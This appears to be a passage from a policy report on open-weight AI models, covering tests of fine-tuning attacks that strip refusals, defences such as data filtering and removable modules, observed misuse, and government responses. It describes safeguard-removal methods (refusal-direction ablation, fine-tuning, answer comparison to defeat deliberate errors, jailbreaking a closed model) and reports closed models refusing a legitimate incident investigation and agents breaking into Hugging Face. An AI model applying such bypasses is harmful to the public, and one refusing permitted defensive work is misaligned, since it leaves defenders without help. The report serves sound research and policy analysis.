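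The hacking training achieved very little. The original model had not refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web searches turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools or stopping too soon, and had little to do with security.

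OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. An internal safety group concluded that even strong fine-tuning did not raise it to that level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and they say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

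Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This flaw supports OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk, because stronger rivals would make gpt-oss's contribution look smaller. But it also means the total risk may be higher, since the models already in circulation may have been more dangerous than the tests showed. Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in risk could add up.

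The hacking result is a poor guide to later models. A year afterwards, Z.ai made GLM-5.2 far better at building exploits through further training alone. GLM-5.2 was a different, much newer model, so gpt-oss might not have improved as much from the same training. But Wallace and colleagues had acknowledged that their training data were small and incomplete, and Z.ai's success shows how much a better-equipped attacker might improve a model's hacking ability.

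Other criticism concerned who made the decision. Three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations wrote in Transformer that OpenAI had compared its model with a changing baseline, under its own framework and without external oversight. SecureBio did help with the testing, but OpenAI set the standard and judged whether the model met it. The researchers add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, and that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have since appeared.

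*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. OpenAI's study was better in this respect because it stated the attacker's skill and budget, so readers can judge which attackers its conclusion covers. It does not cover a government with a larger budget, for example.

### Training for tamper resistance

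Some defences are designed to make a model's refusals survive further training. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during safety training and adjusts the model to make them less effective. Another, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing whenever it deals with a harmful subject.

Hossain and colleagues built a common set of tests for such defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences. For each model and attack, they tried 40 variations to find the most damaging. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that no longer refuses but can't reason is of little use to a criminal.

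Every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and most of the defended ones did about as badly. The best published defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with that defence scored only 0.18 on general knowledge even before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none held against full-strength attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and with 2% harmful material in the training data. In the best case, tuning a defence to that attack cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might therefore protect a company that fine-tunes a model on data with a few bad examples, but it would not stop someone trying to remove the safeguards.

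Most of these models were small, but in a few trials on larger ones the attacks worked about as well or better. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with eight billion. The study tested only defences that make a model refuse, not models that had never learned the dangerous material.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing dangerous texts from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from EleutherAI and UK AISI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on full and filtered versions of the same data.

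The filter searched every document for terms connected with biological threats. The strict version removed any document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version, used in the final stage of training, passed suspicious documents to a small AI model trained to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

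The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions chosen as harmless stand-ins for knowledge about biological weapons, but about as well on other subjects. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original version of this multiple-choice test, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the items that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

They then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

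This is the strongest published result for any defence of open weights, but it was tested against a small attack, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power, since the test questions and biology papers they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody has measured how much it would cost to assemble genuinely dangerous material, or how well fine-tuning on it would work.

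Filtering also cannot stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the passage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it often adds little, because a person who can search for the information can read it without the model's help. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model without knowledge of the field would be a worse research assistant even with a search engine. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

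OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed hazardous biology texts from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology material. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without these cuts. Casper and colleagues suspect that details such as halving some material instead of removing it explain why OpenAI's filtering was less effective. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. For instance, models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate than ordinary ones.

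### Wrong answers instead of refusals

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology. They had another AI rewrite scientific documents to include errors, then mixed these into the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

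Russinovich (2026), of Microsoft, had more success with a related idea in *Fool's Gold*. The defended model refuses harmful requests as usual, but if someone strips out the refusals, it gives fluent answers with crucial mistakes. Russinovich tested the defense on eight models from five families. After an attack, between 51% and 90% of their answers to harmful requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models.

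An attacker can get round this defence by comparing many answers to the same question. Comparing 64 answers per request recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on one model, and considerably more on some others. Russinovich mainly considered attackers who cannot independently check what the model tells them. That may describe a novice who wants to make a weapon and would need a laboratory to discover the mistake. A hacker can run the code to see whether it works, so the defence would probably be much weaker against hackers.

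### Removable modules

Filtering a model's training data removes knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers who need information about viruses. Training a separate model for each group of users would solve this, but frontier models are too expensive to train several times. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to get several versions of a model from one training run. AE Studio, a research company, did the work with Anthropic.

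They add small groups of extra artificial neurons, called modules, to each layer of the model, with one module for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer is then

E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + …

Here x is the input and E₁ is the general part of the layer, which is always on. Each other E is the contribution of one module, and its m is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off, so four modules allow sixteen combinations. Training on a text about viruses always updates the virology module but updates the general part only some of the time. Knowledge of viruses therefore collects in the module, and deleting the module removes most of it.

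Roland and colleagues measure the effect by comparing each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 in a subject means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. In a first test on children's stories, a model with one topic switched off scored 0.61 on that topic, and a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65. Neither score is zero, because much of what a model needs to predict a story is general knowledge of language.

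They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and general performance stayed close to normal. When half of the training data had no subject labels, the modules did better than filtering, with a score on the removed subjects of 0.60 compared with 0.85 for filtering. This could be an advantage, since no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

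For an open-weight release, a developer could delete the dangerous modules, publish the rest, and offer the complete model to vetted users through its own service. It would have to guard the deleted modules well, because switching one back on fully restores the ability. In Anthropic's July reply to the industry's open letter, Dario Amodei mentioned the research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

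The evidence is still limited. To test whether the knowledge could be recovered, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used. The modules withstood the fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues expect a bigger attack to recover some of the knowledge, as it would with filtered models. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help with a real task. They also do not know whether post-training would weaken the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

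### Larger models and overlapping skills

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and 560 times as many as the largest model with modules. Roland and colleagues tested seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that bigger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on a removed subject. That is encouraging, but they add in a post about the paper that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A model's usefulness to an attacker depends on its absolute ability, so a frontier model with its virology module deleted could still be more capable in virology than a small model trained on it.

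Large models may also work out some of what a filter has removed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general facts from hints scattered through their training data. It is unclear how often a frontier model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge from harmless texts.

Dangerous hacking skills are harder to separate from useful ones than dangerous biology knowledge is. A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to understand what an attacker could do with it, and a model trained on ordinary code learns much of what it needs to find flaws. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap so much. The cybersecurity module in their experiment learned from academic papers, and deleting it made the model worse at predicting such papers. That is weak evidence that the model would be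 worse at breaking into a computer.

Much of a model's hacking skill may come from practice rather than from reading about hacking. GLM-5.3, for example, improved through practice during post-training. Leaving security papers out of the original training data would not prevent that, and anyone who downloaded a filtered model could give it the same practice if they had the money. The best-tested defence therefore covers biology, but GLM-5.3 caused alarm because of its hacking, and its safeguards often failed even without retraining.

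### How few developers report such work

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. Ten concern the subjects covered by these experiments, which are choosing training data, making models resist tampering, and testing that resistance. The other six concern releasing a model in stages and tracing copies afterwards. One of the six is how a developer could prove to outsiders that it had left certain material out of the training data. Existing cryptographic methods for this need far too much computing power to use on a frontier model.

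According to the review, an attacker with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this expensive. An attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that lasts thousands of fine-tuning steps, unless the right training data are hard to get. A higher price would deter individuals before it deterred governments or well-funded criminal groups.

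Casper and colleagues also read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a few sentences. None mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after someone deliberately fine-tuned it for harm, and the report for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 covered none of these subjects. Developers may do more than they publish, but they have little commercial reason to do this work. Tamper resistance costs money and can make a model worse at other things, and customers who want to adapt a model freely may prefer one without it.

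## Observed use and misuse of open-weight models

The effects of releasing a model's weights depend on how people use them, and most people use them in private. Outsiders can still count downloads, study the traffic of companies that resell access to models, and examine the crimes that are discovered.

### Downloads and traffic

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion and American ones for 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million.

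These figures are a poor guide to the number of users. Automated software tests fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of employees. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads, so the number of variants of a model is weak evidence of how many people use them.

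Gateways, which pass customers' requests to many models, give a better picture of actual use. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied the gateway OpenRouter in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers the company's own gateway, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* gives a later figure for that gateway.

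| Gateway and date | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, 2025 average | 20% | Under 5% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, 22 August 2026 | 62% | No figure |

Open-weight models are clearly gaining, but neither OpenRouter nor Vercel represents the whole market. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of it, and its customers may differ from Vercel's. Vercel's July figure also counts only the traffic of four Chinese developers that serve their own models. These developers' customers used a hosted service, and could have done the same if the developers had kept the weights private and charged the same prices. The figure is therefore better evidence of demand for cheap models than of demand for published weights.

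### How much money users saved

Nagle and Yue looked for cases where OpenRouter's customers had chosen a closed model that cost more and scored lower than an available open one. Moving all those customers to the better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. The same reduction across an estimated market of $35.1 billion in 2025 would have saved $24.8 billion.

This much-quoted sum is money that customers could have saved but didn't. To estimate what they did save, Nagle and Yue calculated how much more existing users of open models would have paid for closed ones. The result was between $350 million and $1.23 billion, at most 5% of the unrealized savings. Customers may also have had good reasons for paying more, such as the cost of switching or distrust of a foreign supplier. But the estimate leaves out fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own machines,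 the uses that most need public weights.

Open models may also have saved money for people who never used them, by forcing closed developers to cut prices. The price of output from a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, and Carey writes in *Mozilla Report* that Mozilla attributes this largely to open-weight releases. But chips and software improved over the same period, and closed developers were competing with one another. Closed developers also sell cheap models. In July 2026, the average price of an OpenAI token on Vercel's gateway fell by 42% in a month because customers were using more of OpenAI's cheapest model, though nobody knows what OpenAI would charge for that model without open rivals.

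### Research that needed the weights

Some benefits are easier to trace to open weights because the work could not have been done through an API. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier. The company Goodfire, for instance, used the weights to study R1's internal representations of its own reasoning.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that refusals depended largely on a single direction in each model's internal activity. When they suppressed it, the model stopped refusing. This research was a benefit of open weights in that it helped explain why trained refusals are so fragile and gave developers a reason to look for better protection, but it also did harm by giving other people an inexpensive way to remove refusals. Thousands of models altered by this method or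 others now circulate.

### Hugging Face's investigation

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to work out the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

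Hugging Face first tried closed models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused a large part of the work because it involved submitting real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and, by its own estimate, finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

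Running the model in-house, which required having its weights, also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. The company advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had an interest in telling this story. However, it named the model, described the task and said that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This single case doesn't show how often defenders run into the same problem.

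### Abuse imagery

The clearest evidence of harm concerns sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, so the number of still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

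Still images then increased again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. That comparison exaggerates the growth because 2025 was a low year, but the monthly rate was still nearly double that of 2024.

The IWF's counts depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. They also miss material that offenders keep on their own devices or share over encrypted networks, so the true total is higher.

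IWF attributes much of this material to open models, based on what its analysts read in forums where offenders discuss their methods. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for these offenders, who can run them offline with no moderation. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 customised models, some of them trained to depict identified victims. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the operator might trace them. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open image models as the most common tools for making this material.

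The release of several open video models in 2025 also seems to have mattered. IWF's analysts saw offenders adopt them immediately, though IWF does not record this systematically. IWF thinks some offenders switched from images to videos, which would explain why the total rose by only 14% while the number of videos rose more than 260-fold.

Closed services with weak safeguards have also produced abusive images quickly and on a large scale. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. This figure isn't comparable with the IWF's, which counts only images that trained analysts have judged criminal. xAI restricted Grok's image feature that month.

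### Text models without safeguards

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face that their makers had deliberately altered to remove refusals. The count covers January 2024 to early March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies, many of them small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Makers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a new tool let them remove refusals with a single command, and about 338 a month after that.

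An earlier study by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 uncensored models on the same site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That average is misleading because it includes Mistral 7B, a popular general-purpose model that its developer released without trained refusals. Mistral 7B was the most downloaded model on the list, with 20 million downloads, or about 11% of the total, and many people probably downloaded it for reasons unrelated to its lack of safeguards.

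10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications built to use uncensored models. It classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the missing safeguards. It considered the other three quarters ambiguous. The largest group was general chatbots, and many of the security tools could help defenders as well as attackers.

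GPT-5 sorted the applications, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. The applications averaged about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", so many of them probably have few users. They show that people want models without safeguards and can easily get them, but the existence of programs designed for fraud does not show that anyone has been defrauded.

### Criminal and state use

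Fewer documented attacks have used open text models, and investigators have usually identified the model by luck. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, described malware that used a Qwen model to write the commands for collecting files from infected computers. It attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Analysts could identify the model because its name appeared in the malware's code. The malware sent its requests to a copy of the model hosted through Hugging Face rather than carrying its own.

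Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early LLaMA model to gather and process intelligence. The work was easy to attribute because the researchers had described it in a published paper. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to stop it.

Other cases are less clear than they first looked. Researchers at New York University built a prototype of ransomware that ran on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The security company ESET announced its discovery in August 2025, before its origin was known. In June 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined two criminal chatbots called WormGPT. It got them to reveal their instructions and found that one ran on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and the other on xAI's closed Grok.

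The record of misuse is longer for closed models and includes larger attacks. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules. The break-in at Hugging Face also involved closed models, although no criminal was directing them.

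### Why the record is lopsided

Misuse of closed models is easier to discover, which may be why these cases make them look more dangerous than open models for hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI found most of their cases in their own records of accounts, payment details and conversations, whereas a downloaded model creates no such central record. In the Hugging Face break-in, the victim had the attackers' full log on 16 July but still did not know whether they were using a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI was able to identify the models as its own. If the agents had been running on downloaded weights, perhaps nobody could have identified the model.

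Unequal detection rates could greatly skew the public record. Suppose closed developers notice and report 40 of every 100 attacks that use their models, while investigators identify the model in only 2 of every 100 attacks that use downloaded weights. A public record of 40 closed-model cases and 5 open-weight cases would then represent 100 attacks with closed models and 250 with open ones. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the ratio of published cases is almost no evidence of which kind of model criminals use more.

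Some biases also work in the other direction. Developers of closed models decide which cases to publish and may withhold embarrassing ones. People who fear open models have a motive to suspect one whenever the tool is unknown. Hosting companies can also see much of the use of open-weight models, since the largest ones mostly run on their machines. If those companies published misuse reports like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the comparison would be fairer, though it would still miss models that people run at home.

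The bias also depends on the kind of harm. Investigators who find an abusive image may be able to identify the model that made it from the file's metadata, unless the offender has removed that metadata. The victim of a hack often knows about the attack but not about the model used in it. People would notice a disease outbreak, but its cause might stay uncertain for years.

### Marginal risk in imagery, hacking and biology

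Observed misuse supports a considerable marginal risk for imagery. Offenders use open models in large numbers, say they do so to avoid being traced, and train them to depict particular children, so a closed service that keeps records is a poor substitute. The size of the added risk is unknown because some offenders would have used other methods, as the Grok episode suggests. The added risk also varies by release. Another still-image model no better than those already on the forums may add little, whereas the first good open video models appear to have added a great deal.

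There is proof that criminals and states use open-weight models for hacking, but not that the models have let them do much they could not have done otherwise. The commands in the Ukrainian case were simple enough for a programmer to write by hand, and the largest documented attacks used closed models. This is weak evidence that the marginal risk is low, because it is rarely possible to identify an open model after an attack. Most of the cases also date from 2025, long before GLM-5.3. Its weights have been public for little more than three months, and investigations often take longer than that.

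There appears to be no public case of a biological attack aided by an open-weight model. The OECD describes biological and chemical misuse as possible but uncertain, because evidence is limited. The lack of cases is only slightly reassuring, since such attacks would be rare anyway. Even if none had occurred in the 16 months since OpenAI released gpt-oss, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on their rate would be more than two a year. That calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed every attack and discovered which tools the attacker used.

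## How governments have treated open weights

The European Union, the United States and China have all encouraged open-weight models, and all three have begun to look for ways to control them. Most of their measures apply to companies that develop models, host them or supply chips. After a release, a government can therefore still put pressure on businesses that host or sell the model, and influence the developer's next model, but it can do very little about copies people have already downloaded.

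### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act imposes fewer duties on developers who give their models away. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and must license the model so that anyone can use, change and share it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
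|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, security and incident reports | No | No | Yes |

The exemption mainly spares developers paperwork. The AI Office loses less than it might seem to, because it can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone for access.

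Many open-weight models do not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that allow only research, limit the number of users, or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably fail, since it requires a separate agreement from larger companies that sell access to the model. Z.ai has a better case with GLM-5.3, because the guidelines allow reasonable safety conditions and Z.ai can present its security review as one.

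The EU's open-source exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, but the computation threshold used to identify them can miss large open-weight models. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had a trillion parameters but used only 32 billion for each token, and that it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold, although K2 was then one of the strongest open-weight models. The Commission can designate such models on other grounds, but it would have to examine each one, and Moonshot published K2's weights on launch day.

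### When someone modifies a model

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider with duties of its own, but only for what it changed. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company cannot find out how much computation the original used, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

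This test covers a company that rebuilds much of a model, but it misses almost everyone who removes safeguards. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens. On a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the same fine-tuning would take 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the legal threshold is more than 18,000 times higher. A person who removes a model's refusals and posts the result therefore takes on no duties as a provider, although criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the model to commit a crime.

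The high bar does protect the many small businesses that fine-tune a model for their own products. A test based on effects, such as whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, would fit the danger better. But an insurer that fine-tuned a model on its own letters might accidentally weaken the model's refusals and fail the test.

Under the guidelines, if a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider. Meta, for example, withheld its Llama 4 licence from people and companies based in the EU. The rule gives the authorities a company they can enforce against, but that company may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

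### American policy before 2026

In a July 2024 report, NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting powerful models with public weights. It did not rule out later restrictions, but recommended that the government first gather better evidence, if necessary by requiring developers to undergo audits. CAISI's tests have since provided some of that evidence about hacking, but no public federal rule specifies what test result would justify a restriction.

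The Biden administration was more willing to control closed weights than open ones. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that this rule, from January 2025, barred exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models to some countries. In other countries, only certain companies could store them, and only in secure data centres. The rule exempted open-weight models. American export controls generally do not apply to technology that is already public, so regulators had little choice but to exempt weights that anyone could download.

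The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Two months later it published a plan that called on developers to make open models freely available worldwide, according to Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025).

### The order of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models.

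Thirty days would be long enough to learn something useful about an open-weight model. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it finished 25 days after the launch, so with a 30-day wait the result would have come before the weights were released. But the order relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, and a developer in Beijing has little reason to show an unreleased model to American intelligence officials.

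Other parts of the order remain useful after a model's weights are released, because they apply whichever model an attacker uses. The order set up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies look for software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. It also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### The framework that nobody has published

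On 4 August White House staff showed AI companies the framework for carrying out the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and did not clearly define either condition. The framework also stated that nothing in it restricted open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy as its sources for the exemption.

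The government gave up little by making its promise about released models, since it could do little about them anyway. Exempting open models before their release was a bigger concession, because at that stage a bad test result could still lead the developer to change the weights or keep them private.

The exemption may have been short-lived. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

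Outsiders cannot check whether it did. CBS News found in September that the White House had still not released the framework. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

Officials defended the secrecy on national security grounds and because the framework was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the government might need to classify the tests but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the document. Nolan (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put federal oversight of frontier AI under civilian control, argued that such work belongs in an agency whose decisions people can see and question.

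Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. Those developers arguably have the greatest need to see the rules, because they have to meet the standard before they publish, and a small company cannot work toward a threshold it has never seen.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a boost (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That seems doubtful, because the voluntary American review never applied to them. The exemption spared American open-weight developers a wait of up to 30 days that their Chinese competitors would not have faced.

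### Proposals to ban Chinese models

Parts of the administration wanted to go further against Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the launch of Kimi K3 had revived earlier efforts to effectively ban them. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List. The White House had considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

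In late July, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Officials also discussed sanctions and forbidding American cloud companies to do business with the Chinese developers. They backed off for the time being after an outcry from Silicon Valley, The Decoder adds. Senator Tom Cotton continued to press the matter, writing to the commerce secretary on 29 July that he was concerned about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models (Cotton, 2026).

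Of these proposals, a ban on downloading models already in circulation would have been close to unenforceable, as Tom's Hardware notes, because people can run the weights on private machines. Rules for hosting companies would have had more effect, but mainly on the largest of these models.

The case of Z.ai suggests that an Entity List designation does not effectively cut off American access, although Axios describes it that way. The Commerce Department put the company, then called Zhipu, on the list in January 2025. The designation restricts what companies may export to Z.ai, but it has not prevented Americans from downloading what Z.ai publishes. Vercel and Epoch AI, for example, have both used GLM-5.3.

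A wider ban would also have hurt American businesses, such as Cursor, that build on Chinese models. The government would have had to decide whether a Chinese model that an American company had retrained was still Chinese.

### How Anthropic's models went offline

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act against a closed model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of security partners.

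On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, although the government had not ordered a worldwide shutdown. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

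The directive gave no details of the security concern. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

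On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stopped a larger number of harmless programming requests.

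Most of this would have been impossible with a downloaded model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Fable was offline. If researchers had then found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, the US government could have told American hosting companies to suspend it, and Z.ai could have offered a filter, but people who already had the weights could have kept using the model unfiltered.

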